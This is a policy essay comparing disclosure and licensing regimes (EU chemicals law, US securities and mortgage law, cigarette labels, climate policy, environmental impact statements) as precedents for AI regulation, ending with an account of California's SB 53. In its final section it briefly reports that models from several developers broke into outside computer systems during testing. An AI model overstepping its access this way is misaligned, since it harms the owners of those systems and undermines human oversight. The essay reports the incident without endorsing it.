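| Evaluation | The European Chemicals Agency checks the data | A fifth of full registrations by the end of 2023 |
| Candidate list | Authorities identify substances of very high concern | 250 entries by 2025 |
| Authorisation list | Companies need permission to keep using a substance | 59 entries by 2025 |

REACH is one of the closest precedents for requiring disclosure before licensing, since officials use registration data to help decide which substances should need approval. The main difference is that the EU enacted the approval stage in the same law as registration, so its supporters did not have to win a second political fight. An AI law could set dated stages in the same way.

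Very few substances need approval. To get it, a company generally has to show that it can control the risks, or that the benefits outweigh them and no suitable alternative exists. The law set firm deadlines for companies to register but no deadline for the European Commission to add a substance to the authorisation list, which has grown slowly.

Data quality has been another problem. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment found in 2018 that around a third of the registrations it examined for high-volume substances did not meet the requirements. The European Chemicals Agency originally had to check only 5% of registrations, a minimum the EU later raised to 20%.

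The Commission promised in 2020 to revise REACH. It planned to publish a proposal in 2022, then in 2023, and then, under new leadership, in 2025. In September 2025, the Commission's internal review board rejected the study of the proposal's likely effects, and the revision slipped into 2026.

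## Why did securities law stay with disclosure while mortgage law went further?

American drug and chemical laws grew stricter over time, but securities law moved partly in the other direction. From 1911, officials in many states could refuse to let a company sell an unsound investment. In 1933 Congress chose a federal system based on disclosure, and in 1996 it took away the states' power to refuse many offerings. Mortgage law began with disclosure in 1968, and by 2010 Congress required lenders to check that borrowers could repay.

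### Approval came first

Kansas passed the country's first general securities law in 1911. The state's banking commissioner, Joseph Dolley, pushed for it after hearing from a former neighbour about a land scheme in New Mexico (Ress, 2023). Nevada had tried disclosure two years earlier, but only for mining companies, according to Allen Matkins' *No Blue Sky For Almost A Half Century*.

The Kansas law went much further than disclosure. Officials could bar a company from selling securities if its plan of business was unfair or if the investment did not "promise a fair return". Lawyers call this merit review. Such statutes became known as blue sky laws because people said that nothing but the blue skies of Kansas backed some of the securities. Within two years 23 states had passed one, according to the Wisconsin Department of Financial Institutions' *A Brief History of Securities Regulation*.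 Securities firms challenged the laws, but the Supreme Court upheld them in 1917.

It is hard to say how well merit review worked. Dolley claimed to have blocked hundreds of dubious ventures, but Ress (2023) points out in *The First Securities Law* that the fees Dolley's office collected suggest a smaller operation. A state could also do little about a seller who mailed offers from outside its borders.

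### Why Congress chose disclosure

After the 1929 crash, the Senate approved a bill that would have let the federal government decide which companies could issue securities, on the merits of their business. Congress instead adopted a rival bill that required companies to disclose information and left the judgement to investors. James Landis helped draft it, influenced by Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis. The SEC Historical Society's *Wrestling with Reform* contrasts Brandeis's long-standing support for transparency with the approach of Midwestern reformers such as Dolley. President Roosevelt had also told Congress that the government should not appear to guarantee the soundness of any new security.

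Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company cannot sell securities to the public until it has filed a registration statement describing itself and the offering, and the statement has taken effect. Under the original law, the statement took effect automatically after 20 days. The government could block or suspend it if it was false or incomplete in some important way, and investors could sue over false statements. But a company with a bad business plan could still sell shares if it described the plan accurately.

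The system worked differently in practice, as Platt shows in *The Administrative Origins of Mandatory Disclosure* (2024). When the law took effect in July 1933, companies sent dozens of statements to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which ran the system until Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) a year later. A staff of about a dozen found serious faults in every statement. Their director, Baldwin Bane, had them write to each company, listing the faults and inviting corrections, instead of opening formal cases. The companies understood that a formal case might follow if they refused.

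These "deficiency letters" became routine. By 1941 about four-fifths of statements received one, and companies often waited much longer than 20 days. Platt argues that the Act authorised none of this, and that Bane did it because the agency had too few people to run the system Congress had designed. The letters turned private lawyers and accountants from opponents into partners who did much of the correcting. Many people came to believe that the agency was approving offerings on their merits, which it occasionally did.

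Some reformers thought Congress had chosen the wrong model. William O. Douglas, a law professor who later chaired the SEC, argued in *Protecting the Investor* in 1934 that the Act fell "far short of accomplishing its purposes" and that a lasting cure for the evils of high finance would need direct controls. Landis defended the Act in *Should the Federal Securities Act of 1933 be Modified*, noting that it drew on much of the states' experience. The SEC kept to the original aim. In its review of the system, the SEC (1969) said the law was meant to inform investors, not "to shield the public from ventures deemed to be of dubious merit".

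The 1933 Act left the blue sky laws in place, so a company selling shares nationwide could face one federal review of its disclosures and dozens of state reviews, some of them on the merits. The National Securities Markets Improvement Act of 1996 ended this for "covered securities", which include shares listed on the main exchanges, mutual funds and many private offerings. States may no longer require sellers to register these securities or impose merit standards on them (Wisconsin Department of Financial Institutions, *General Information*). For funds and many private offerings, states now receive only a notice (Wyoming Secretary of State, *Industry Information*). States kept the power to prosecute fraud, and some still review the merits of smaller offerings that the 1996 Act does not cover.

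Many states had already exempted shares listed on the main exchanges, which limited the effect of the 1996 Act. But the Act is still a clear case of federal disclosure rules outlasting and displacing a stricter system.

### The case for leaving it to investors

There is a good case for relying on disclosure in securities law, because a risky investment can still be worth buying at the right price. Suppose a mining company's shares have a one-in-four chance of being worth $400 each and will otherwise be worth nothing. A share is then worth $100 on average, and if the company discloses the odds honestly, buyers can refuse to pay more. Someone who spreads money across 20 such companies with unrelated risks has only a 0.3% chance (0.75^20) of losing everything. An official who assessed the companies one at a time might ban them all because each will probably fail.

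Merit reviewers have made this kind of mistake. In 1980, Massachusetts stopped ordinary investors in the state from buying Apple's first public shares because officials thought the shares were too risky.

Investors who never read a disclosure also get some protection from those who do. When professional analysts find bad news in a filing, they sell, and the price falls for everyone.

It is less clear whether mandatory disclosure improved markets. According to Joel Seligman's *The Historical Need for a Mandatory Corporate Disclosure System* (1983), hardly any of the system's critics during the New Deal questioned the need for it. That debate came later. In a 1964 study of new share issues, the economist George Stigler found that buyers did little better relative to the market after the Act than before it, though their returns varied less. But in 1989 Carol Simon found that buyers of new shares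 in little-known companies outside the New York Stock Exchange had overpaid badly before the Act and did not afterwards.

The strongest evidence comes from 1964, when Congress extended the disclosure rules to large companies whose shares traded outside the exchanges. Michael Greenstone, Paul Oyer and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen estimated in 2006 that shares in the most affected companies gained between 11.5% and 22.1% more than expected from the time the rules were proposed until they took effect. Investors apparently valued the information, though some of their gain may have come at the expense of company insiders. These studies compare mandatory disclosure with weaker disclosure, so they don't show whether merit review would have done better.

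False statements remain the system's main weakness. When the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts, Congress responded with stricter rules for auditors and executives, but did not give the SEC the power to judge whether a business was a good investment.

### Mortgage forms that borrowers misread

Mortgage law also began by giving information to the customer, but Congress kept adding to it.

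| Year | Law | Main requirement for lenders |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | Truth in Lending Act | Tell borrowers the cost of a loan in a standard form |
| 1975 | Home Mortgage Disclosure Act | Publish how much they lend in each neighbourhood |
| 1989 | Amendments to the 1975 Act | Report each application, with the applicant's race, sex and income and the outcome |
| 1994 | Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act | Give extra warnings and avoid certain terms on very expensive loans |
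| 2010 | Dodd-Frank Act | Check that the borrower can repay |

Many states already required lenders to disclose loan terms before 1968, as Durkin notes. The Truth in Lending Act added a single measure of the cost of credit, the annual percentage rate (APR), which combines interest with certain fees. In principle, a borrower could compare two lenders' rates much as an investor compares two bonds.

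The price of a mortgage depends on the borrower, and lenders could change it late in the process. McCoy (2007) describes how subprime lenders, who served people with weaker credit, could attract customers with low prices they would never get. The lender could promise a higher price after the customer had paid a large application fee, then raise it again at signing. Because each borrower got a separate price, one borrower's careful reading didn't protect others. A family also can't spread its risk across 20 mortgages.

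Even accurate forms often failed to inform people. In 2005 two FTC economists tested 819 recent borrowers in 12 places across the country, giving half of them the usual forms for two hypothetical loans and the other half a new form (Lacko and Pappalardo, 2007, *Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures*). Of the borrowers given the usual forms, half could not identify the loan amount, about a third could not tell which loan was cheaper, and two-thirds did not recognise that they would pay a penalty for refinancing within two years. The economists also interviewed 36 borrowers about their own mortgages, and some appeared to learn important terms of their loans only during the interview.

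Borrowers with good credit also had trouble. Those with prime loans answered 62% of the questions correctly, compared with 60% for subprime borrowers. The new form helped both groups and raised the overall average from 61% to 80%, but 30% of borrowers failed to notice a large final payment whichever form they used. The experiment covered only fixed-rate loans. Many subprime loans were harder to understand, with rates that jumped after two or three years.

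So almost 40 years after the first law, better disclosure could still have helped a good deal, but it would have left many borrowers unaware of terms that could make them lose their homes. In *Improving Mortgage Disclosures* (Lacko and Pappalardo, 2008), the same economists said the FTC's own cases had shown that existing disclosures did not prevent deception.

### Mortgage data that outsiders could use

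Congress wrote the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 for different readers. Community groups suspected banks of redlining, or refusing to lend in certain neighbourhoods, often because black people lived there. Regulators had the power to collect figures on this but had not used it. The Act, which required banks to publish the figures, passed the Senate by 47 votes to 45 and the House by 177 to 147, and only with a clause that it would expire after five years. *The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act at Thirty-Five* (Fishbein and Essene, 2010) recounts that it lapsed briefly before Congress made it permanent in 1987.

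The early mortgage figures gave only the number and value of loans in each neighbourhood, and anyone who wanted them had to collect paper copies from each lender. The figures often showed few loans in black neighbourhoods, but banks could reply that few people there had applied.

Journalists helped change mortgage disclosure law. In 1988 the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* reported that lenders made five times as many loans in white middle-income neighbourhoods as in comparable black ones. The newspaper then made a freedom of information request to a federal regulator and obtained records on individual applicants, which showed that savings institutions rejected black applicants about twice as often as white ones. In 1989 Congress required lenders to report every application, including those they turned down. A House committee had rejected the change before the full House narrowly passed it.

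The first national figures, published in October 1991, showed that lenders turned down black and Hispanic applicants two to three times as often as white applicants. Lenders answered that the figures left out credit histories, debts and the size of the down payment. The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston decided to collect the missing data.

### The Boston study

In *Mortgage Lending in Boston*, Munnell, Browne and colleagues (1992) surveyed 131 lenders in the Boston area. They requested 38 further facts about every black and Hispanic person who had applied to those lenders for a conventional mortgage in 1990, and about a random sample of 3,300 white applicants. They chose these facts after talking to people who made lending decisions. After removing incomplete and unsuitable records, they had 3,062 applications, 722 of them from black or Hispanic applicants.

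They then estimated how each fact changed the odds of rejection and tested whether race still mattered when everything else was equal. The model was ln[p/(1 − p)] = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + c × race, where p is the probability of rejection, each x is a fact about the applicant, loan or property, and race is 1 for a black or Hispanic applicant and 0 for a white one. The estimate of c was 0.68, so being black or Hispanic multiplied the odds of rejection by e^0.68, or almost two.

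Doubling the odds matters most to borderline applicants. A white applicant with a 2% chance of rejection would have about a 4% chance if black or Hispanic and otherwise identical. A 10% chance would become 18%, and a 50% chance would become 66%. The average across the white applicants would rise from 11% to 17%. The original gap of 2.7 to 1 had shrunk to about 1.6 to 1, so the missing facts explained much of it, as the lenders had said, but not all of it.

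The study also suggested how this could happen without any written policy. Lenders approved 97% of minority applicants with flawless records. But more than 80% of all applicants had some flaw, and lenders seemed more willing to overlook flaws in white applicants. An examiner reading a single rejected file would almost always find a plausible reason for the decision, so the pattern was visible only across many files.

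One objection to the method was that the model still left out relevant facts. American Banker's *Boston Fed's Bias Study Was Deeply Flawed*, a critique by the economist Mark Zandi, added several facts, including whether the applicant's credit history met the lender's guidelines. This cut the excess rejection rate from 60% to 23%. Correcting apparent data errors, such as a loan recorded at 946% of the home's value, cut it to 14%. But a lender's view of whether someone met its guidelines may reflect bias, so including it could hide the discrimination the study was trying to measure.

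Glennon and Stengel (1994), two economists at a federal bank regulator, re-examined the data in *An Evaluation of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston's Study*. They agreed that there were many errors, but correcting the obvious ones barely changed the results. They also tried several other models, some of which fitted the data better, and race still had a large effect. They called their finding a "qualified confirmation" because they could not check everything with the data available.

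Critics also argued that if lenders held minority applicants to a higher standard, the ones they accepted should default less often, yet foreclosure rates were similar in white and minority neighbourhoods. Browne and Tootell, who co-wrote the study, replied in 1995 that average default rates cannot show whether lenders applied the same standard to both groups. Suppose lenders accept white applicants with up to a 5% risk of default but minority applicants only up to 3%. Of 100 white borrowers, 80 have a 1% risk and 20 have a 4% risk, an average of 1.6%. Of 100 minority borrowers, 20 have a 1% risk and 80 have a 2.5% risk, an average of 2.2%, so they default more often even though they faced the stricter rule.

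The argument continued for years. Day and Liebowitz (1998), in *Mortgage Lending to Minorities*, concluded that irregularities in the data had biased the results, and Harrison (1998), in *Mortgage Lending in Boston*, found no significant evidence of discrimination using different statistical methods. Bostic (1996), in *The Role of Race in Mortgage Lending*, found racial differences only among marginal applicants, which fits the original account fairly well. On balance, the original study gave good evidence that some Boston lenders treated similar applicants differently in 1990, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

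More recent estimates also conflict. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) used confidential data that included credit scores and computer-generated recommendations. It found an unexplained gap of only one to two percentage points, at least part of which was due to unobserved risks. NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending* describes research that found more bias, with loan officers wrongly rejecting at least 740,000 minority applicants between 2009 and 2015.

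Regulators did not wait for researchers to agree. In September 1992, shortly before the Boston study appeared, the Justice Department brought its first case accusing a bank or savings institution of a pattern of mortgage discrimination, using a power it had held for 24 years. It brought twelve more over the next five years. Bank examiners stopped judging minority applicants' files one at a time and began comparing them with white applicants' files.

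The data could have this effect because racial discrimination in lending was already illegal, so nobody had to persuade Congress that it was wrong or decide how much to allow. A 1977 law on lending in poor neighbourhoods also let regulators consider a bank's record before approving a merger, so community groups could take their complaints to those regulators.

### What the 2008 crisis added

By the 1990s, critics were complaining less about too little lending and more about harmful lending. The 1994 Act covered refinancing and home equity loans with very high interest rates or fees. It restricted terms such as penalties for early repayment and prohibited lenders from routinely making these loans without considering whether borrowers could repay. However, it did not cover loans to buy a home, and lenders could avoid it by keeping rates and fees just below its thresholds.

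The Act also required the Federal Reserve to prohibit unfair practices in mortgage lending more generally. The Fed chose to collect more data first and did not issue a broad rule until July 2008, after the subprime market had collapsed. From 2004, lenders had to report the prices of their more expensive loans, and the Fed's first analysis found significant racial differences at about 260 lenders. Regulators referred more than 100 to the Justice Department in the following years.

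Those reports could help find lenders who overcharged minority borrowers, but they were much less useful for finding loans that would fail, because they left out credit scores, borrowers' other debts and the value of the home. They could not settle the dispute between consumer groups, who had often warned about abusive loans and high default rates, and lenders, who replied that subprime credit let more people own homes.

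When house prices fell, the losses spread well beyond the people who had signed the loans. Foreclosures lowered the value of neighbouring homes, taxpayers rescued banks, and the recession eliminated more than eight million American jobs. Most of these people could not have protected themselves by reading a mortgage form. Even a borrower who fully understood a bad loan might have taken it because rising prices made it seem safe.

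In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress therefore prohibited lenders from making most home loans unless they determine, reasonably and in good faith, that the borrower can repay. This duty took effect on 10 January 2014, as Kliebard notes in the National Law Review. CFPB (2013), the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rule implementing the duty, gives lenders some legal protection if they make "qualified mortgages", a category of safer loans. Fees on these generally cannot exceed 3% of the loan, while fees above 5% trigger the protections of the 1994 Act, according to a later CFPB rule.

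The lender decides whether to make the loan and no official approves it in advance, so the loan itself is not licensed. The borrower can sue if the lender skipped the check. But in 2008 Congress required states to license mortgage brokers and loan officers who work outside banks.

The crisis also hurt professional investors who had bought bonds backed by these mortgages. They had long disclosure documents, though many misdescribed the loans. In 2010 Congress required sellers of many such bonds to keep 5% of the risk, but it still did not ask officials to decide which bonds were good enough to sell.

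The 1929 crash was also a disaster, yet it led to a disclosure law, so a disaster alone does not explain why mortgage law went further. Reformers had reason to choose different remedies after the two crises. In 1933 they mostly blamed sellers who had hidden the truth from buyers, which honest disclosure could fix. In 2010 the loans themselves were part of the problem, and they had hurt people who were never offered such a loan.

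### Who would read AI disclosures?

Some customers of AI companies resemble investors. A bank choosing a model can compare published test results, run its own trials and switch suppliers. If its main worry is that the model will make mistakes in the bank's own work, disclosure may be enough.

But a hospital can suffer a cyberattack carried out with a model it never bought, and an engineered pandemic could kill people who have never used AI. These victims cannot demand a lower price in return for the risk or avoid it by choosing another developer. In this respect they are like the workers who lost their jobs in 2008.

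Investors in an AI developer will only partly protect the people its systems could harm. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, but shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth, so their expected loss is at most $5 billion. Even with perfect disclosure and full legal liability, the share price would reflect no more than a tenth of the expected damage.

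Disclosure can still help bystanders if someone reads it for them and can act on it, as newspapers, community groups and prosecutors did with the mortgage data. The prosecutors had a law against discrimination to enforce. A law that only requires an AI developer to publish and follow its own safety framework lets prosecutors punish the developer for violating the framework, but not for writing one that accepts too much risk. Lawmakers who want disclosure to protect bystanders would also need to set at least a basic standard of care.

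Patterns will also be harder to find in AI reports than in mortgage data. The Boston researchers could compare thousands of similar decisions by 131 lenders, while only a few companies build frontier models. Even common events such as attempted fraud would yield useful statistics only if every developer counted them the same way.

The Boston researchers used the published mortgage data to work out what to ask lenders next, though the data did not prove discrimination either. Lenders cooperated partly because their regulators supported the survey, which took them an estimated 4,500 hours and $135,000 in total to answer. An AI disclosure law could give an agency the right to send developers similar follow-up questions, so that the agency would not depend on their goodwill.

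## Does a mild rule make a stricter one less likely?

A mild rule is most likely to block a stricter one if it stops other authorities from going further or convinces people that the problem is solved. But it can help a stricter rule pass by creating groups that want more regulation and making regulation cheaper.

### How a first step becomes the last

The way Congress writes a disclosure law can prevent a stronger rule from following it. Congress may preempt state law, as it did for securities in 1996, so that no state can try a stricter rule. Or it may let an agency receive reports but not investigate them, so the agency finds little evidence for a stronger law.

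Politics can have the same effect. Once a law has passed, voters may believe the government has dealt with the problem, and lawmakers can claim credit and turn to other subjects. Companies hire staff and build routines around the rule, and some come to like it. Suppose, as a made-up example, that reporting costs any AI developer $5 million a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company earning $10 billion, but 10% for one earning $50 million. The large company may well defend the reporting rule, which burdens its smaller rivals more, and oppose a licensing law that could delay its own products.

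### Cigarette warnings

In January 1964 a committee advising the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. That June the FTC issued a rule requiring cigarette packs and advertisements to warn that smoking is dangerous and may cause death from cancer and other diseases. The rule never took effect, because Congress overrode it with a milder law in 1965. From January 1966, the law required each pack to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". It also barred federal, state and local authorities from requiring any other health warning on packs or, until July 1969, any health warning in advertisements.

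Tobacco companies had good reasons to accept a weak national warning label. It protected them from stronger labels in the 50 states, and when sick smokers sued, the companies could reply that the pack carried a warning.

The law did not block all stricter rules. As the ban on advertising warnings neared expiry, federal agencies proposed new restrictions, and Congress had to return to the subject. In 1970 it passed a law that strengthened the warning label and banned cigarette advertisements on radio and television. But the same law permanently barred states from regulating cigarette advertising on health grounds.

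The warning laws later helped block FDA regulation of cigarettes, an effect their text did not mention. In 1996 the FDA tried to regulate cigarettes as devices for delivering nicotine. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against the agency in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), partly because Congress had passed six laws on smoking and health since 1965. The majority inferred from these laws that Congress had chosen its own way of regulating tobacco and had left no role for the FDA. A disclosure law for AI could reduce this risk by stating that it leaves other agencies' existing powers unchanged.

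Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco products in 2009, 44 years after the first labelling law. New products now generally need the agency's authorisation, although cigarettes already on sale in early 2007 could stay on the market. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, supported the law, while some of its rivals complained that the law would protect its lead.

It is hard to say how much of the delay the labelling law caused. The tobacco industry was powerful enough that it might have prevented FDA regulation for decades anyway. The states also kept their power to tax cigarettes and ban smoking in public places, and the share of adults who smoked fell from about 42% in 1965 to about 21% in 2009. But the 1965 law did prohibit stronger warnings.

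### Experiments on public support

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments on how voters, environmental activists and government officials respond when companies volunteer to limit their own environmental damage. Fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict government rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. The same could happen with an AI disclosure law, which would normally cover all the leading developers, though a legal duty may reassure people more or less than a voluntary promise does.

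Six experiments on climate policy came closer to the choice lawmakers face, because the mild measure was itself a government policy. Participants read about a carbon tax of $40 per ton and about a rule that would enrol households in renewable electricity plans unless they opted out. In the simplest version, half the participants could only accept or reject the tax. The others could choose the tax, the enrolment rule, both or neither.

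| Comparison | People | Support for tax alone | Support for tax with mild policy on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 201 | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat of the first | 401 | 72% | 63% |
| Description stressed the tax's costs | 399 | 46% | 38% |
| Costs stressed, new participants | 402 | 45% | 26% |
| Same, but the mild policy concerned pensions | 400 | 44% | 44% |

The second and third differences could be due to chance, but the overall pattern is fairly clear. The pension result helps to explain the pattern, because a pension rule would also have reduced support for the tax if people had simply disliked adopting two policies at once.

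The same effect appeared in another of the experiments, which recruited 641 graduates of a public policy school, about half of whom had worked in roles that influenced policy. Support for the tax was 76% among those who considered it first and 59% among those who had first decided about the enrolment rule.

In the last experiment, either of two pieces of information removed the effect. Support for the tax was 70% when participants considered it first and 60% when they considered the enrolment rule first. But among participants who considered the enrolment rule first, support for the tax was 72% when the researchers also told them that the rule would do little to reduce emissions, and 73% when they learned instead that the government could use the tax revenue to cut other taxes. Support for the enrolment rule hardly changed. If the same holds for AI, supporters of disclosure can admit, without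 losing much support for it, that it would not stop a dangerous model, and the admission might protect support for licensing.

Seth Werfel's *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017) reports experiments with more than 14,000 people in Japan, where the government had asked households to save electricity after the Fukushima nuclear accident. Some participants filled in a checklist of energy-saving actions they had taken, then said whether they supported a higher tax on carbon emissions. According to Stanford News' *Stanford graduate student finds that emphasizing individual solutions to big issues* (2017), they were about 13% less likely to support the tax than people who received no checklist. The effect was larger among those who had taken more actions, and a checklist with only one very easy action had no effect. These results fit Werfel's explanation that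 people oppose further measures when they feel they have already done enough.

Other studies have found no such effect. Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025), in *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, showed people in Iran and Australia different mixtures of lifestyle changes and government policies. Support for government action stayed high whichever mixture they saw. The first experiment had only about 100 people in each group, so it could easily have missed an effect as large as the average one in the carbon tax experiments. The second, with about 200 in each group, would probably have detected it. However, participants in both experiments only rated the mild measures and did not adopt any, so they may have had less reason to feel that the problem was solved.

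Who pays for the strict policy also seems to matter. *Moderating spillover* found that thinking about one's own green behaviour rarely reduced support for climate policy, and only under certain conditions, one being that the costs appeared to fall on individuals instead of industry. The costs of licensing AI would fall first on a few large companies, which suggests a weaker effect than for a carbon tax. The effect could grow if people saw licensing as the reason they had to wait for better models.

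None of these experiments tested AI disclosure, and there appears to be no newer one that does. Researchers could run a simple, direct test by telling a random half of participants about an AI disclosure law and then asking everyone whether they support licensing.

Polls show that Americans still wanted stronger rules after the first frontier disclosure laws passed in 2025. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a June survey of 1,690 adults, 80% supported giving the federal government authority to block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. But many respondents may never have heard of the disclosure laws, and the polls cannot show whether support would have been even higher without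 them.

### When mild rules build support

Climate policy researchers also have a more hopeful theory, called policy sequencing. *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with Germany and California. In Legal Planet's *What stands in the way becomes the way*, one of the co-authors explains that lawmakers should ask what prevents a strict policy now and choose first steps that remove those barriers over time. The barriers might be high costs, industry opposition, a lack of expertise, or fear that other countries will benefit without doing their share.

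Germany's support for renewable energy is the standard example. From 2000 the government guaranteed high prices to producers of solar and wind power. Demand for solar panels grew, and manufacturers learned to make them more cheaply. The policy also gave companies, workers and farmers income from clean energy, so they wanted the government to go further. Jonas Meckling and colleagues argued in 2015 that governments should therefore build up green industries before trying to put a high price on carbon. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* gives the same advice, because at first the companies that climate policy threatens are powerful and few groups have a strong interest in supporting it.

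Many countries have adopted mild climate policies before stricter ones. *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters* (Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff, 2022) examined the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters and found a consistent pattern of policy sequences leading towards carbon pricing. This makes it hard to argue that mild rules usually prevent strict ones, but it does not show that the early policies caused the later ones. A country whose voters grow steadily more worried about the climate would probably adopt mild policies first and strict ones later, even if the mild ones had no effect on what followed.

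Some evidence also suggests that starting with strict rules can backfire. *An empirically based dynamic approach to sustainable climate policy design* surveyed 3,306 Germans and found that forcing people to adopt carbon-neutral lifestyles would provoke strong resistance, even among those who would make the same changes voluntarily. But rules for AI developers would restrict most people's daily lives much less.

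A disclosure duty differs from a solar subsidy in an important way, because it pays nobody. Solar companies lobbied for more climate policy because they profited from it. The closest equivalent in AI would be independent evaluators, the outside bodies that test models or check developers' safety claims. A law that required developers to hire them would create an industry with an interest in stricter testing, whereas a law that only required developers to publish documents would not. (Evaluators who depend on developers for business might also hesitate to criticise them.)

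The theory also suggests designing a first law around the obstacles to licensing. Disclosure can help with some of them, such as the lack of agreed tests, but it does little to ease the fear that foreign developers would overtake American ones. A first law meant to lead to licensing would therefore need other measures alongside it, such as negotiations with other countries.

### Which disclosure systems improve

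In *What Makes Transparency Sustainable?* (2009), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil studied 15 American disclosure systems to find out why some improve and others decay. They counted a system as improving if it covered more of the problem, became more accurate and attracted more users. The systems for company finances, mortgage lending and school performance improved in all three ways. Those for toxic pollution, nutrition labels and campaign donations improved in some. Those for labour union finances and workplace hazards improved little.

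In their view, disclosure rules naturally tend to decay because a few companies bear the burden and have good reason to organise against it, while the benefits are spread across many people who each gain a little. Congress often passes a disclosure law in a hurry after a scandal or disaster, and public support fades as news coverage does.

An organised group of users, such as the pension funds that rely on company accounts, can counteract this. So can a division among the companies that have to disclose. Some food manufacturers, for example, came to support federal nutrition labels to avoid many different state rules and to advertise healthier products. Where both conditions exist, a disclosure system tends to improve steadily. Campaign finance has strong user groups, but the politicians who must disclose gain little from disclosing, so its rules get stricter after scandals and weaker in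 between.

Frontier AI seems to have some of both. Researchers, journalists and safety groups read developers' reports closely, and a developer that tests its models carefully may want its rivals to disclose how little they test. That is a reason to expect AI disclosure to improve, but better disclosure need not lead to stricter regulation. Company accounts have become much more detailed since the 1930s without leading to federal merit review. A disclosure system that works well may even weaken the case for stricter rules.

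Weil, Graham and Fung (2013), in *Targeting Transparency*, advise policymakers to look for alternatives to disclosure when there is no agreed way to measure a risk, when nobody can explain the risk clearly to the public, or when the agency lacks the capacity to oversee the system. They also think a ban may be better if some companies would leave an unacceptable hazard in place despite disclosure. For catastrophic risks from AI, at least the agreed measurements and the agency capacity are missing. Supporters of starting with disclosure could reply that they want it partly to develop both, while Weil and colleagues are mainly judging whether disclosure can reduce a risk by itself.

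### Environmental impact statements

Since 1970 the National Environmental Policy Act has required federal agencies to publish a detailed statement of the likely harm and the alternatives before taking any major action that would significantly affect the environment. Once an agency has done this properly, it may go ahead.

The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). The US Forest Service wanted to permit a ski resort in Washington State. Its statement predicted that the resort would reduce the local mule deer herd by 15%, while state officials feared a loss of 50%. A lower court held that the Forest Service needed a full plan for limiting the damage. The Supreme Court ruled instead that the Act prohibits only "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". The Forest Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if it had expected the whole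 herd to disappear.

Impact statements have some effect, since agencies change some projects while preparing the statements, and opponents can sue if a statement leaves out something important. But the Tellico Dam in Tennessee shows their limits. In 1972 a court halted construction because the impact statement was inadequate. The agency building the dam wrote a better one, and work resumed the next year. In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped the dam under a different law, the Endangered Species Act of 1973, because the dam would have destroyed the habitat of a small fish called the snail darter. Disclosure could not satisfy that law, so Congress had to pass a special exemption before the agency could finish the dam.

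Congress wrote several such laws in the early 1970s. The Clean Water Act of 1972, for example, made it illegal for a factory to discharge pollutants into a river without a permit. Requiring impact statements probably did little to bring these laws about, since Congress passed them within a few years of the 1970 Act and in response to the same public concern, but it did not prevent them either. The 1970 Act also left states free to go further. California's version requires agencies to reduce serious environmental harm where feasible, unless they find that a project's other benefits outweigh the harm.

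The federal duty itself has never become a duty to avoid harm, and recently it has weakened. Impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average, and developers of roads, power lines and other projects complained about the delays. In 2023 Congress set deadlines and page limits for the statements, and in 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to give agencies much more freedom in deciding what the statements cover.

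## What have the frontier AI disclosure laws produced so far?

Of the three American frontier disclosure laws, only California's SB 53 is in force. It took effect in January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's laws begin in January 2027. The American evidence therefore covers less than a year in one state, and much of what developers tell officials there is confidential. The best evidence comes from mid-2026, when models from several developers broke into outside computer systems during testing. The public learned of these cases mainly from the companies and the press, and SB 53 probably would not have required developers to report most of them.

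### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he called the new law a blueprint for other states.

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have heavier duties. The law deals only with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

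A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer tests for dangerous abilities, protects unreleased models from theft, and manages the risks of using its models internally. But the developer chooses its own danger thresholds and safeguards. If it makes an important change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

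Every frontier developer must also publish a report when it releases a new or substantially changed model. A smaller developer's report need only cover basic details such as the model's languages and intended uses. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how involved outside evaluators were. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what they removed and keep the full text for five years.

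Other reports go only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Every three months, a large developer normally sends it a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

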